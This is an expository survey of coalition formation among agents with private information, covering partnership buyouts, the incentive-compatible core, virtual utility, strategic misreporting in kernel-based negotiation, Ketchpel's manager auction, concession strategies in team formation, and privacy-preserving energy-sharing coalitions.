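Two equal partners can submit sealed bids for their asset. The higher bidder takes it and pays the other the difference between the bids. In equilibrium, a partner with value v bids v²/2. If the values are 0.8 and 0.4, the bids are 0.32 and 0.08, so the first partner pays 0.24 for a half worth 0.4 to it and 0.2 to the seller. A partner can still lose if the values are close. With values of 0.5 and 0.4, the seller receives only 0.045 for a half it values at 0.2. Each partner agrees to the procedure because, given its own value, it expects to gain on average.

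The US Federal Communications Commission once planned to allocate cellular telephone licenses by lottery. Cramton and colleagues argue that the applicants would have done better to form a cartel, which would be certain to win, and then bid among themselves for the license as equal partners. A lottery creates a sole owner, so even resale can't make the allocation fully efficient.

Balanced ownership can help a coalition decide who takes over a shared asset, or which town should accept a waste dump that several towns need. It doesn't help with the two-agent project, where neither agent can take over the other's contribution. It may also fail if one partner's private information affects how much the asset is worth to the others. Moldovanu finds in *How to Dissolve a Partnership* that unequal information then becomes a major obstacle, whereas with private values the main obstacle is unequal ownership.

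### When no honest agreement is stable

The need for honest reports can also leave a group with no stable agreement. Suppose the scientist, the backer and the president must choose between a standard product and one that uses a new technology. Only the scientist knows whether the technology is ready, and the others think the odds are even. The right product is worth 90 to the three together, and the wrong one is worth 50. They can pay each other, but no court could measure how well the product did, so their payments can't depend on it. Any pair can earn 50 on a project that doesn't need the scientist's knowledge.

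If the scientist always recommended the right product, each founder could have 30 and no pair would leave. But suppose the scientist gets enjoyment worth 2 from working on the technology while it still has problems to solve. To get honest advice when the technology isn't ready, the others must pay the scientist at least 2 more for recommending the standard product than for recommending the new one. But they must pay at least as much for recommending the new product to get honest advice when the technology is ready, so they can't get honest advice in both cases.

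The founders therefore have to choose without reliable advice. Together they get 70 on average, or 71 if they always choose the new technology and count the scientist's enjoyment. Each founder belongs to two of the three pairs, so the pairs' shares add up to at most 142. The pairs could earn 150 in total on their own, so some pair always wants to leave. A partner may have to offer the scientist 1 more than the scientist gets on average to be sure of attracting them, but this isn't enough to close the gap of 8. The scientist's personal benefit of 2 therefore prevents an agreement that would have been worth 90.

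The coarse core, in which a coalition may act only on common knowledge, is empty here once contracts must be incentive compatible. Rajiv Vohra found in 1999 that this can also happen in exchange economies, although Wilson had proved that their coarse core is never empty without this requirement. Forges and Serrano call this "a real challenge to core theory", because the coarse core is larger than the versions of the core that let coalition members share information at the interim stage.

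The guarantee fails because an average of two honest plans may give agents a reason to lie. In an ordinary exchange economy, the grand coalition can match any timetable of smaller coalitions by giving each agent the average of what it would receive from them. Suppose, however, that an agent either needs gloves in pairs or can use any glove. One coalition offers it one pair or four left gloves, and another offers one pair or four right gloves. An agent that needs pairs chooses the pair both times. If the grand coalition averages the two plans, the second option becomes two left and two right gloves, so an agent that needs pairs can get two of them instead of one by pretending that it can use any glove.

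The grand coalition could keep the agent honest by choosing between the plans at random, but the payments might then balance only on average. According to Forges and Serrano, Roger Myerson proved in 2007 that one version of the core is nonempty if agents can transfer money and the transfers need to balance only on average. Signing early doesn't always help, because Forges, Mertens and Vohra found economies in which even the ex ante core is empty once contracts must be incentive compatible. *Incentives and the Core of an Exchange Economy* (Forges, Minelli and Vohra, 2002) surveys this literature.

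### Virtual utility

Myerson's version of the core uses *virtual utility*, which adjusts an agent's payoff for the cost of keeping other types honest. Suppose the backer wants to hire the scientist for a project that earns 50. The scientist's cost is 20 or 40 with equal probability, and only the scientist knows which. If the backer offers 40, the scientist always accepts and the backer gains 10. If the backer offers 20, the scientist accepts half the time and the backer gains 15 on average. The backer therefore offers 20, even though the project would also be worthwhile at a cost of 40.

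The backer acts as though the high cost were more than 50. In general, the virtual cost of the high-cost type is

c_H + (α / p_H)(c_H − c_L),

where c_H and c_L are the two costs, p_H is the probability of the high one, and α measures how expensive it is to stop the low-cost type from claiming a high cost. If the agreement gives the backer as much as possible, α is the probability of the low cost, ½. The virtual cost is then 40 + 20 = 60, which is more than 50, so the backer gives up on the high-cost scientist. If the project earned 70, the backer would offer 40 and always go ahead. An agreement that cares more about the low-cost scientist's gains has a smaller α, and at α = 0 the virtual cost is the true one.

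The same idea gives the best rule for the original two-agent project. Each agent's virtual cost is 4/3 of its true cost, and the agents go ahead when their virtual costs add up to at most 1, which means their true costs add up to at most 3/4.

Myerson used virtual utilities to extend solutions such as the Shapley value to agents with private information. *A Generalization of the Harsanyi NTU Value to Games with Incomplete Information* (Salamanca, 2018) tests this extension on three players. Any two can carry out a project that costs 10 in total. The project is worth 10 each to players 1 and 2. It is worth 10 to player 3 with probability 0.9 and 5 otherwise, and only player 3 knows which.

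Players 1 and 2 can work together and gain 5 each. If player 1 works with player 3 instead, a fair agreement gives player 1 only 4.75 on average, or 4.5 if it must be incentive compatible. Players 1 and 2 therefore prefer each other, and player 3 may be left out because there is a 10 per cent chance that its value is low. Myerson's extension of the Shapley value doesn't reflect this disadvantage, since it gives 10/3 each to players 1 and 2, and also to player 3 if its value is high. Salamanca proposes a different solution that also requires the smaller coalitions to divide their gains fairly, but shows that this solution doesn't exist for every game.

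### Lying in kernel-based negotiation

Researchers on multi-agent systems have studied lying in specific protocols. *On Safe Kernel Stable Coalition Forming among Agents* (Blankenburg and Klusch, 2004) examines a protocol in which software agents first tell each other how much they would contribute to every possible coalition. The agents add up these contributions to find each coalition's value, then merge coalitions step by step and divide the earnings according to the kernel, which balances the threats between any two members.

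Research has found that an agent can safely hide what it could earn alone. Suppose a car dealer can sell one of its own cars to a local customer for 2,000 euros. It can report that it would earn nothing alone and subtract 2,000 from its reported contribution to every coalition. Its payment from the others then falls by 2,000, but it keeps the 2,000 from its own sale. The agents' threats against one another stay the same, so nobody gains or loses. A partner may still discover the hidden sale if the dealer has to give it up to help that partner, because the partner can compare the dealer's reported contribution with the price of the partner's own car.

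An agent can gain by exaggerating its contribution to a coalition that it doesn't intend to join. In one example, agents 1 and 2 can earn 5 together, agents 1 and 3 can earn 1, and agents 2 and 3 can earn 2. Any agent alone earns nothing, as do all three together. If everyone is honest, agents 1 and 2 form a coalition in which agent 1 receives 2 and agent 2 receives 3. If agent 1 overstates by 3 what it would contribute to a coalition with agent 3, its threat to leave agent 2 becomes stronger. The same coalition forms, but agent 1 receives 3.5 and agent 2 only 1.5.

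If agent 1 overstates by 5, the coalition with agent 3 seems to be worth 6 and forms instead. Agent 1 is entitled to 4.5 but has to supply the 5 it invented, so it ends up 2.5 worse off than if it had been honest. Each unit of overstatement gains agent 1 half a unit until, at 4, the coalition with agent 3 looks as good as the one that would form if agent 1 were honest. Agent 1 therefore does best by overstating by just under 4, which gains it almost 2.

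The other agents can't detect the lie, because each agent's contribution depends on abilities that only it knows. Blankenburg and Klusch still consider such fraud impractical, because the liar has to wait for everyone else's reports and then simulate the negotiation for a number of possible coalitions that grows exponentially with the number of agents. This is weak protection in small groups, since three agents can form only seven coalitions. Even in a large group, an agent may find a profitable lie without looking for the best one. If the agents submitted their reports simultaneously, it would be harder to choose a safe lie, but they would still have a reason to lie.

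Honest mistakes can do just as much harm in this protocol. In another example, agent 2 can earn 3 with either agent 1 or agent 3, while agents 1 and 3 can earn only 1 together. In the kernel, agent 2 gets 2.5 of the 3, whichever partner it joins. If agent 1 hasn't received agent 3's report and guesses that agents 2 and 3 could earn only 2, it offers agent 2 just 2. Agent 2 then joins agent 3 instead, and agent 1 gets nothing.

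## An auction that decides who bears the risk

Ketchpel's 1994 protocol uses offers, whereas kernel-based negotiation requires every agent to report what it would contribute to each coalition. In each coalition that forms, one agent becomes the *manager*. It guarantees its partner a fixed payment and keeps whatever the coalition earns, so the two can work together even if they disagree about how much that will be.

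### From offers to pairs

The protocol has five steps:

1. Each agent tells the others how much it would pay them to join it.
2. Each agent ranks the offers it has received by the profit it expects.
3. The agents use these rankings to pair off.
4. Each pair holds an auction, which selects the manager and sets the partner's payment.
5. The process repeats, with each manager negotiating for its pair as if the pair were a single agent.

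Three rounds can therefore bring eight agents together. After a merger, a manager still owes its first partner the agreed payment, even if another agent manages the larger coalition.

The third step is a version of the *stable roommates problem*, in which people rank each other and try to pair off so that no two of them would rather be together than with their assigned partners. A central program can find such a pairing quickly if one exists, but Ketchpel considered a central program unsuitable for agents that don't trust one another. The protocol instead uses a procedure from Ketchpel's earlier paper, *Coalition formation among autonomous agents*. Each agent works down its list, proposing to the best candidate it hasn't asked, and accepts any proposal that improves its position. With n agents, this takes time proportional to n³.

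### Rising and falling bids

In Ketchpel's example, agent A expects the coalition of A and B to earn 100, and agent B expects it to earn 80. A has offered B 60 because A thinks B does more of the work, while B has offered A only 15. Both want to manage, because each expects to keep more as manager than by accepting the other's offer. A would expect to keep 100 − 60 = 40 instead of 15, and B would expect to keep 80 − 15 = 65 instead of 60.

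In general, an agent wants to manage if its estimate is higher than the two offers added together. This gives four cases:

- If both estimates are above the sum of the offers, both agents want to manage. They raise their offers one step at a time until one of them would rather accept the other's offer.
- If only A's estimate is above the sum, A manages and pays what it offered.
- If only B's estimate is above the sum, B manages on the same terms.
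- If neither estimate is above the sum, neither agent wants to manage. They lower their offers until one of them would rather manage than accept what the other now offers.

The example is a rising auction, with steps of 1:

| Round | A offers B | B offers A | A expects as manager | B expects as manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 15 | 40 | 65 |
| 1 | 61 | 16 | 39 | 64 |
| 2 | 62 | 17 | 38 | 63 |
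| 3 | 63 | 18 | 37 | 62 |

In round 3, B would rather have 63 from A than the 62 it expects as manager, so it stops bidding. A becomes the manager and owes B 63 whatever the coalition earns. A loses money if the coalition earns less than 63, but it regrets being manager if the coalition earns less than 81, because it could have accepted 18 from B instead. If the coalition earns more than 81, B would rather have been the manager.

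### Who manages, and at what price

Ketchpel proved that the agent with the higher estimate always becomes the manager. In a rising auction, the sum of the offers grows by 2δ each round, where δ is the step size, and each agent keeps bidding while the sum is below its own estimate. The sum reaches the lower estimate first, so the agent with that estimate stops and the other becomes the manager, provided the steps are small enough that the sum can't pass both estimates in one round. In a falling auction, the sum reaches the higher estimate first, and the agent with that estimate becomes the manager. If the sum starts between the two estimates, only the agent with the higher one wants to manage.

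The second theorem concerns the price. Write m for the manager's first offer, p for the partner's first offer and v for the partner's estimate. A rising auction stops in the first round k in which

m + p + 2kδ ≥ v.

The total increase in the manager's offer, kδ, is therefore at least (v − m − p)/2 and exceeds it by less than δ. Adding m shows that the price is within one step of

(m + v − p)/2.

In the example, this is (60 + 80 − 15)/2 = 62.5, and the actual price is 63.

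The manager's own estimate doesn't appear in this formula, so A would have paid 63 even if it had expected 200. When B stops bidding, A learns that B's estimate is about 80, while B learns only that A's is at least 81. If the agents don't mind revealing their estimates, they can skip the bidding and calculate the price, which may save a lot of time. With steps of 1, the auction takes 5,000 rounds if the lower estimate exceeds the sum of the offers by 10,000.

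Ketchpel's proof of the second theorem covers only rising auctions. In a falling auction, the offers stop falling when their sum is near the manager's estimate, so that estimate has to replace v in the formula. Suppose A had first offered 70 and B 40. The offers would fall to 65 and 35, and A would manage and pay 65. Using B's estimate in the formula would give 55. If only one agent wants to manage at the start, there is no bidding and the price is m.

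The formula also suggests that both agents should start with low offers. If both started at zero, B would get 40, half of its own estimate. But an agent that makes low offers ranks low on the others' lists. Ketchpel therefore rejected the conclusion that all agents would offer zero.

### Why the partner keeps bidding

The partner can gain by bidding as if its estimate were higher than it is. Each unit of exaggeration raises the payment it receives by half a unit, as long as the other agent still becomes the manager. If B bids as if it expected 98 instead of 80, it stops in round 12 and receives 72 instead of 63.

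If B goes on bidding for one more round, A stops first. B has to manage and pay A 28, so by its own estimate it keeps only 52. B doesn't know A's estimate, so it has to weigh a higher payment against the risk of having to manage. Suppose B thinks A's estimate is equally likely to be anywhere between 80 and 120, that A bids honestly and that the steps are tiny. B then does best by bidding until the offers add up to about 93. This raises its expected payoff from 62.5 to 65.8, but creates a one-in-three chance that B becomes the manager even though A has the higher estimate. The first theorem therefore holds for the estimates that agents act on, which may not be their real ones.

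A can't lower its payment by hiding its own estimate, since the price doesn't depend on that estimate. But A may not know in advance that it will be the manager, and then it has the same reason to exaggerate as B. Sandholm et al. (1999) criticize the method because nothing motivates self-interested agents to follow it. The two agents with private costs faced the same problem in their joint project, where no voluntary and self-financing rule could make honesty fully efficient.

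### The winner's curse

The first theorem also implies that if the agents' estimates differ only because each contains some error, the auction gives the risk to the agent whose error is higher. This doesn't increase the total gain, because the coalition in Ketchpel's model earns the same amount whoever manages it. When Cramton and colleagues gave a shared asset to the partner who valued it most, the total gain did increase, because the asset was worth more to that partner.

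Suppose the coalition will earn 80, and each agent's estimate is equally likely to be 20 too high or 20 too low, independently of the other's. Each agent's estimate is correct on average, but the higher of the two is 100 in three cases out of four, so the manager's estimate averages 90. Economists call this the *winner's curse*, because winning an auction is a sign that the winner overestimated the prize.

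The price limits the harm to the manager from overestimating the project. If both agents start with the same low offer and bid honestly, the manager pays half of its partner's estimate. That estimate averages 70, so the partner gets 35 on average. The manager expects to keep 55 on average and keeps only 45, but that is still more than half of the 80. The partner, by contrast, tends to accept a fixed payment when it has underestimated the project.

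The winner's curse gets worse as coalitions merge. Suppose eight agents combine in three rounds, and each misjudges every coalition's earnings by its own fixed percentage, drawn uniformly between −20 and +20. The most optimistic of the eight wins every auction it enters and ends up managing everyone. On average, it overestimates the earnings by about 16 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for the manager of a pair.

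A careful agent would allow for this. When B stops bidding at 63, A learns that B expects about 80. If both estimates are equally reliable, A should lower its own from 100 to 90 and expect to keep 27 instead of 37. A would still rather manage than accept 18. But if A could earn 30 alone, it regrets joining B even before the work begins. It can't back out, because the auction takes place only after the two have agreed to form a coalition.

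Kittsteiner (2003), in *Partnerships and double auctions with interdependent valuations*, found a similar problem when partners bid to buy each other out and each knows something that affects the asset's value to both. The bidders face both a winner's curse and a loser's curse, and may prefer not to take part. Kittsteiner proposes letting either partner veto the buyout. The ordinary auction works without a veto when each partner's information has little effect on the asset's value to the other.

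People may not make the necessary correction. In *The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022), participants overbid substantially for a prize of uncertain common value, although they priced comparable lotteries at their expected payoff outside an auction. The experiments traced the overbidding to how bidders estimate the prize's value, which they do before choosing a bid strategically.

The outcome is more lopsided if only one agent has good information. Suppose A knows exactly what the coalition will earn, while B knows only that the amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 120. Both start with the same low offer, and B stops when the offers add up to its average estimate, 80. If the coalition will earn more than 80, A manages and pays B 40. If it will earn less, A stops first and B manages. B therefore takes the risk only when the coalition earns less than average, and it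 gets 35 on average while A gets 45. B could try to avoid this by never stopping first, but A could then bid past the true value and leave B owing a large payment. Li (2009), in *Partnership Dissolution and Proprietary Information*, studied two related auctions for an asset that is worth the same to both partners. The only equilibrium involves randomized bids, and the uninformed partner suffers what Li calls an "ownership's curse".

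### One optimist is enough

The damage is more serious when the agents should have stayed apart. Suppose A and B can each earn 30 alone, so they should work together only if the coalition will earn more than 60. With a fixed payment, they can agree to work together even if only one of them expects more than 60. That agent bears the loss if it is wrong, so its partner has no reason to warn it.

Suppose the coalition would really earn 50, and each agent's error is equally likely to be anywhere between −20 and +20. Then the chance that they can agree on a coalition depends on whose estimate counts:

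| Condition for forming the coalition | Chance of forming it by mistake |
|---|---|
| Either agent expects more than 60 | 44% |
| The average of the two estimates is above 60 | 12.5% |
| Both agents expect more than 60 | 6% |

Requiring both agents to expect a gain would prevent most of these mistakes, but it would also stop many good projects that only one agent recognizes. Averaging the estimates uses all the available information, but the agents would have to report them honestly.

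Having more partners to choose from makes mistakes more likely. If A considers ten such projects, each with a different partner and an independent error, it has a 94 per cent chance of expecting more than 60 from at least one. The rankings in the second step then direct A toward the projects it has overestimated most.

### Whether the manager can pay

The fixed payment protects the partner only if the manager has enough money to pay it, and the auction may even favor an agent that doesn't. Suppose both agents know that a project will earn either 160 or nothing, with equal odds. B has plenty of savings and A has none. They start with equal low offers, and B assumes that A will keep its promise. B stops bidding at 40, because at that price it expects to earn 40 as either manager or partner. A would bid up to about 53, since it keeps the profit if the project succeeds and loses nothing if it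 fails. So A wins and promises B 40, but B gets paid only half the time. On average, A receives 60 and B receives 20.

B could protect itself by asking A to deposit the 40 in advance, but this would exclude agents with good projects and little cash. Pommey, in *Partnership Dissolution with Cash-Constrained Agents*, examines the same problem among partners who want to buy each other out. An efficient buyout is more likely to be possible if the partners with little cash start with larger shares.

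A manager may also refuse to pay even when it has the money. A court could enforce the contract, but going to court is expensive. Blankenburg (2013), in *Coalition Formation among Rational Agents in Uncertain and Untrustworthy Environments*, therefore designed a payment protocol in which an agent that doesn't pay on time makes itself worse off. The agents also rate their partners' past performance and share the ratings. For coalitions that may fail completely, Blankenburg lets each agent limit the risk it will accept and divide its resources among several coalitions, so that it doesn't lose everything if one fails. Ketchpel's manager has no comparable protection, because its obligations grow with each merger it manages.

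### Why the pairs may not last

Even with accurate estimates and honest managers, the pairing procedure can produce unstable coalitions. Sometimes no stable pairing exists. Suppose the scientist prefers the backer to the president, the backer prefers the president to the scientist, and the president prefers the scientist to the backer. Each prefers any partner to none. If the scientist and the backer pair up, the backer will leave for the president, who is alone. The other two pairs break up in the same way.

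The procedure may also miss a stable pairing, because no agent asks the same candidate twice. Agent A may ask agent B while B has a better partner, and B may later ask A when A also has a better partner. If both partners then leave, A and B may want to work together, but neither will ask again. Ketchpel's procedure guarantees only that an agent never settles for a worse partner until every better one has refused it once.

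Building coalitions from pairs can also prevent a valuable larger coalition from forming. Suppose the three founders earn 20 each alone, 35 in any pair and 90 together. Any two founders earn less as a pair than they do separately, so all three may stay apart and earn 60 in total. Ketchpel recognized that an offer might depend on a pair's prospects of merging with others. A founder who looked ahead could accept a temporary loss, but would have to trust the third founder to join later on reasonable terms.

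In *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees*, Sandholm, Larson and colleagues (1998) proved that this kind of loss can be arbitrarily large. To guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible total, an algorithm must examine at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways of dividing n agents into coalitions, and Ketchpel's algorithm examines fewer. For ten agents, the minimum is 512 of the 115,975 possible divisions. Sandholm and colleagues start with the grand coalition and all the ways of splitting it in two. Together, these include every possible coalition, and the best division among them earns at least a tenth of the maximum for ten agents. Also checking the division in which everyone works alone raises the guarantee to a fifth. However, their method assumes that examining a coalition reveals its value.

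*Coalition Formation with Uncertain Task Execution* (Hanna, 2006) mentions Ketchpel's auction among earlier approaches to uncertain rewards but has a central planner choose the coalitions. Each task has several parts, and a coalition earns nothing unless it finishes all of them. No agent knows in advance how much of its limited resources a part will use. The planner therefore chooses each coalition based on its expected reward plus what the agents could still earn later with the resources they have left. The agents are fully cooperative, so they don't need an auction to decide who bears the risk.

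Self-interested agents could instead use the *leveled commitment contracts* that Sandholm et al. suggest, which let an agent withdraw by paying a penalty set in advance. Suppose A could earn 30 alone, B could earn 40 alone, and A has promised B 63. Before they start, A finds out exactly what the coalition will earn. With a penalty of 23, A does better by withdrawing whenever the coalition would earn less than 70, the total the two could earn apart. B gets 63 either way, because if A withdraws, B earns 40 alone and receives the penalty of 23. But to set the right penalty, the agents need to know what B could earn alone, and B has a reason to understate it because a lower figure would justify a higher penalty.

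## Forming teams when costs are hidden and time is short

Ketchpel's auction can take thousands of rounds, which does no harm as long as the delay doesn't change what the coalition earns. But a company that asks for bids on a large job may pay less the longer it waits, or hire the first team that comes forward.

Kraus, Shehory and Taase (2004), in *The Advantages of Compromising in Coalition Formation with Incomplete Information*, study tasks of this kind. Each task has several parts, and each part needs a different agent. Every agent knows the price of the task and which agents can do which parts. Each agent knows only its own cost, but it can estimate the others' from what such work usually costs.

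### One offer per round

The three researchers first presented their protocol in 2003. A trusted manager runs it:

1. The manager announces a price for each task.
2. In each round, the manager puts the agents in random order. On its turn, an agent either accepts an offer it has received or proposes a coalition, stating who would do each part and what each member would be paid.
3. An agent that makes an offer has to wait for all the answers and can't accept another offer in that round. Offers expire when the round ends.
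4. If every member accepts, the coalition submits a binding bid. The first capable coalition wins the task, and the manager chooses at random between simultaneous bids.
5. The prices of the remaining tasks fall, and the agents without a coalition try again.

The winners get paid only when they finish the whole task. All offers pass through the manager, which can detect and penalize private deals.

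Since an agent can make only one offer per round, it first ranks the coalitions it could propose. Under the *marginal* strategy, it ranks them by estimated profit, which is the price minus the members' estimated costs. Under the *expert* strategy, it prefers coalitions in which it can do a part that few or no other members can do. Sixteen agents can form 65,535 coalitions, but only 1,820 of these have exactly four members, so the ranking stays manageable if tasks have few parts.

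### Dividing the price

The agent then decides what to offer. Write P for the starting price, δ for the fraction by which it falls each round, and b_i for the estimated cost of member i. After r reductions, a coalition of n members expects a profit of

N = P(1 − δ)^r − Σ b_i.

Under *equal* division, member j receives b_j + N/n, its estimated cost plus an equal share of the profit. Under *proportional* division, it receives b_j + N · b_j / Σ b_i, its estimated cost plus a share of the profit proportional to that cost. Suppose a task pays 150 and its three parts usually cost 30, 30 and 40. Equal division pays the members 46.7, 46.7 and 56.7, while proportional division pays them 45, 45 and 60.

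The third rule approximates the kernel, which balances the members' threats against each other. The agent starts from any division and repeatedly moves money between the two members whose threats differ most. To calculate the threats, it also has to estimate what agents outside the coalition would earn.

An agent can also make a concession and settle for a fraction α of its estimated profit. Under equal division, it then asks for

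b_j + αN/n

and leaves the rest to its partners. With α = 0.8, an agent whose equal share of the profit is 16.7 asks for 13.3 and offers each of its two partners an extra 1.7.

### Why equal offers get refused

Agents who all want an equal division can still disagree, because they calculate the equal share from different costs. Suppose agent A proposes the task above to B and C, and offers B 46.7, which is the usual cost of B's part, 30, plus an equal share of the profit, 16.7. B's real cost is 33, so it would gain only 13.7. B calculates that the three costs add up to 103 and that an equal share of the profit is 15.7. B refuses, because an agent following this strategy accepts only offers that give it at least as much as the coalition it would propose itself.

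If A's own cost is average, B refuses whenever its cost is above average, because each extra unit of cost lowers B's gain from the offer by one unit but lowers the equal share it demands by only a third of a unit. If each member's cost varies around its average with a standard deviation of 2, and nobody has a better coalition in mind, B and C both accept A's offer only about 28 per cent of the time. In a team of five, all four partners accept about 8 per cent of the time.

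A concession solves this problem. If all three agents use α = 0.8, B needs a gain of only 12.5, and A's offer would give it 15.3. The partners then accept more than 99 per cent of the time.

These refusals come from the rule agents use to judge offers, and a concession makes that rule less strict. The theorems on truthful reporting don't make the refusals unavoidable, because everyone can be almost certain the task is worthwhile.

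### What the simulations found

Kraus and colleagues tested these strategies in six settings, ranging from 6 agents with two three-part tasks to 16 agents with five four-part tasks. Four settings had as many agents as parts. The other two had more parts than agents, so the agents couldn't do all the tasks. The researchers generated up to 1,500 random configurations for each setting. The average cost of each part was between 1 and 99, and an agent's actual cost varied around that average with a deviation of 2. Tasks paid 1.5 times the sum of their parts' average costs. Each agent had a 40 per cent chance of being able to do an ordinary part and a 15 per cent chance of being able to do a specialized one.

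Each agent knew all the costs in one version, but only its own cost and the average for each part in the other. In the 2003 experiments, the expert strategy had earned more when agents knew only the averages, and the marginal strategy had earned more when they knew all the costs.

In the first concession experiment, one agent varied α while the others demanded their full equal share. The agent did best at α = 0.8 when costs were private and at 0.9 when everyone knew all the costs, though in the second case 0.8 was about as good. Asking for 2 per cent more than an equal share sharply reduced its profit.

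When costs were private, total profit rose significantly if every agent conceded 20 per cent, and agents using the marginal strategy then did about as well as those using the expert strategy. When all costs were known, a concession by every agent didn't help those using the marginal strategy. This fits the example with A, B and C, because agents who know all the costs calculate the same equal share for a given coalition, so there are no errors for a concession to offset.

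Proportional division earned slightly less in total than equal division with a 20 per cent concession. Kernel division earned much less than equal division. Agents using it often offer a weak agent no profit, and an agent that expects an equal share will refuse such an offer.

### Two meanings of stability

An agent that switched from equal to kernel division while the others kept to equal division lost money. If all the others used kernel division, an agent gained by switching to equal division. The kernel is supposed to produce stable coalitions, but Kraus and colleagues distinguish a stable coalition from a stable strategy. A *coalition* is stable if its members have no reason to leave once it has formed. A *strategy* is stable if no agent gains by using another one while everyone else keeps to it, so kernel division was not a stable strategy here.

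To measure the second kind of stability, they calculated the average amount one member could demand from another. A member can demand half the difference between the two members' threats, up to the other's whole payoff. For example, if A would lose 2 by leaving without B, and B would lose 10 by leaving without A, then A can demand 4 from B.

| Division rule | Average demand, private costs | Average demand, known costs |
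|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Kernel with 20% concession | 2.14 | 1.76 |
| Equal | 4.34 | 4.86 |
| Equal with 20% concession | 5.12 | 5.11 |
| Proportional | 5.33 | 5.47 |

The kernel has the lowest average demand, as expected. The average doesn't reach zero because the agents use estimates and stop adjusting once no demand exceeds 0.1. Conceding is the strategy that earns the most, but it raises the average demand under both rules, which means members have stronger claims against each other. Kraus and colleagues conclude that groups that concede are the least stable, although their figures for proportional division are higher.

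These demands are irrelevant under the protocol because agents can't leave a coalition once it has formed. The kernel therefore rewards agents for threats they can't carry out, and agents who use it lose time on offers that others refuse. The kernel might do better if members could leave, but the simulations didn't include this case. Even then, a low average demand wouldn't guarantee that a coalition lasts, because a group of members might still earn more by leaving together.

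### Is conceding a dominant strategy?

Kraus and colleagues found that an agent did best by conceding about 20 per cent when nobody else conceded. When everyone conceded 20 per cent, an agent didn't gain by switching to any of several other values of α they tried, and they call this an *experimental equilibrium*. They also call the 20 per cent concession dominant, which would mean that it is an agent's best choice whatever the others do. Their experiments don't show this, because they didn't report what an agent should do if the others concede half their profit, or if each concedes a different amount.

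Kraus and colleagues also used a single number for what an agent asks for and what it accepts. An agent could instead ask for a full equal share in its own offers but accept 80 per cent of one from others. In the example with a price of 150, if the others concede 20 per cent, both partners would accept an equal division about 96 per cent of the time. The agent making the offer would then gain 16.7 instead of 13.3. This might fail if its partners had more generous offers from another agent, which is common when several coalitions compete. Agents could also start with high demands and lower them each round. Kraus and colleagues do not report testing either strategy.

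The best concession probably also depends on how uncertain the costs are. An average part costs about 50, and actual costs usually differ from the average by only a few units. A fifth of an agent's profit is enough to cover errors of that size. If costs varied five times as much, the agents would probably have to concede more or accept more refusals.

Finally, Kraus and colleagues suggest that agents gain by conceding because prices fall each round and the first coalition to form wins the task. Their formula multiplies the price each round by a discount factor, which they set at 0.01. This would remove 99 per cent of the price every round, so they presumably mean that it falls by 1 per cent. At that rate, with a price of 150 and costs of 100, an agent would have to wait seven rounds to lose as much as it gives up by conceding 20 per cent of its profit. The risk of losing the task or a scarce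 partner to another coalition is therefore probably the stronger reason to concede. An experiment that varied the discount and the competition separately could confirm this.

### Agreeing while revealing less

The agents in these simulations never report their costs, but they need a fairly accurate idea of what others' work costs. Many other protocols have agents exchange detailed figures before they choose partners. Companies may not want competitors to see such figures, and households may not want neighbors to know when they are at home.

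An early solution was to share only what each agent would gain or lose from working together. Blankenburg and Klusch's *BSCA-P* (2006) lets two agents or coalitions merge by dividing the added value equally, so neither needs to know what the other already earns. Suppose agent 1 can run a service at a cost of 1, and agent 3 can earn 3 by selling the result to its own customers. They report −1 and +3 and divide the gain of 2 equally, so agent 3 pays 2 to agent 1 and each gains 1. Agent 1 does not learn how much agent 3 earns from its other business.

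A positive report still suggests that an agent wants a service from the other side, and agents still have a reason to understate what they would gain.

#### Sharing only planned trades

*Coalition Formation with Limited Information Sharing for Local Energy Management* (Rickard, Falugi and Kerrigan, 2026) applies limited disclosure to buildings with their own power generation and batteries. The grid charges more for electricity than it pays, so a building with power to spare and one that needs power can save money by trading directly. To calculate the full saving, the buildings would have to share their expected consumption, generation and battery limits, and solve an optimization problem for every possible merger.

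Instead, each building plans as if it were alone and shares only how much it intends to buy from the grid or sell to it in each period. Two buildings or coalitions can then be sure of saving at least

Σ (p_buy − p_sell) × min(|Q₁|, |Q₂|),

where Q₁ and Q₂ are their planned trades with the grid, and the sum covers the periods in which one plans to buy and the other to sell. Suppose the grid charges €0.30 per unit and pays €0.10. If one building plans to sell 5 units at noon and another plans to buy 3, they can exchange 3 units and save €0.60 together. Neither has to change how it uses its battery, so the saving is certain as long as their plans are accurate.

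The method merges the pairs with the largest guaranteed savings first and repeats until no merger within the size limit guarantees a saving. The total cost therefore can't be higher than if every building acted alone. But the formula misses savings that require new plans. If one building plans to sell electricity at noon and the other plans to buy it in the evening, the formula gives a saving of zero, even though the second could store the first's electricity in its battery.

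This omission turned out to matter a lot in a larger group. The table gives the average cost per building in euros for one day, planned in advance, with at most seven buildings in a coalition:

| Method | 8 buildings | 70 buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Every building alone | 454 | 239 |
| Sharing planned trades only | 430 | 232 |
| Pairwise mergers with full information | 431 | 157 |
| One central plan without a size limit | 430 | 101 |

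With eight buildings, sharing only planned trades was as good as central planning. With 70, it saved €7 per building, while pairwise mergers with full information saved €82. But sharing only planned trades was much faster. In a separate test with ten buildings that updated their plans during the day, it took 4,067 seconds instead of 63,432. The average cost fell from €496 to €489, compared with €478 under full information.

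When plans change during the day, Rickard and colleagues check every coalition at each step and dissolve any whose members would pay less separately. They prove that this keeps the total cost no higher than acting alone, provided the forecast for the current step is correct. But because the check covers only the current step, a coalition could pass it by draining batteries that its members will need later. The guarantee therefore holds only if the cost of acting alone is measured from the same battery levels.

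The guarantee also covers only the total. Buildings in a coalition don't pay each other for energy, so the one that supplies 3 units at noon loses €0.30 in sales while the other saves €0.90. A self-interested supplier would refuse unless it received at least €0.10 per unit. Any price between €0.10 and €0.30 per unit would benefit both, but they would have to negotiate it, and each might then misstate its plans. The researchers leave internal prices and formal privacy guarantees to future work.

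#### Hiding or blurring the figures

Agents may be able to use more information without revealing it. *Privacy-Preserving Peer-to-Peer Energy Trading via Hybrid Secure Computations* (2025) uses *secret sharing*, in which each participant splits a number into pieces that reveal nothing separately but let the group calculate a joint result. It combines this with encryption that allows calculations on encrypted numbers. These methods keep agents' figures private but can't ensure that they are true.

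Agents also need to decide who calculates each coalition's value. *From Necklaces to Coalitions* (2026) proposes a way for them to divide the calculations without communicating, so that each agent evaluates only coalitions it belongs to. An agent has little reason to be careful when evaluating a coalition it will never join. However, even a member that calculates a value correctly may misreport it.

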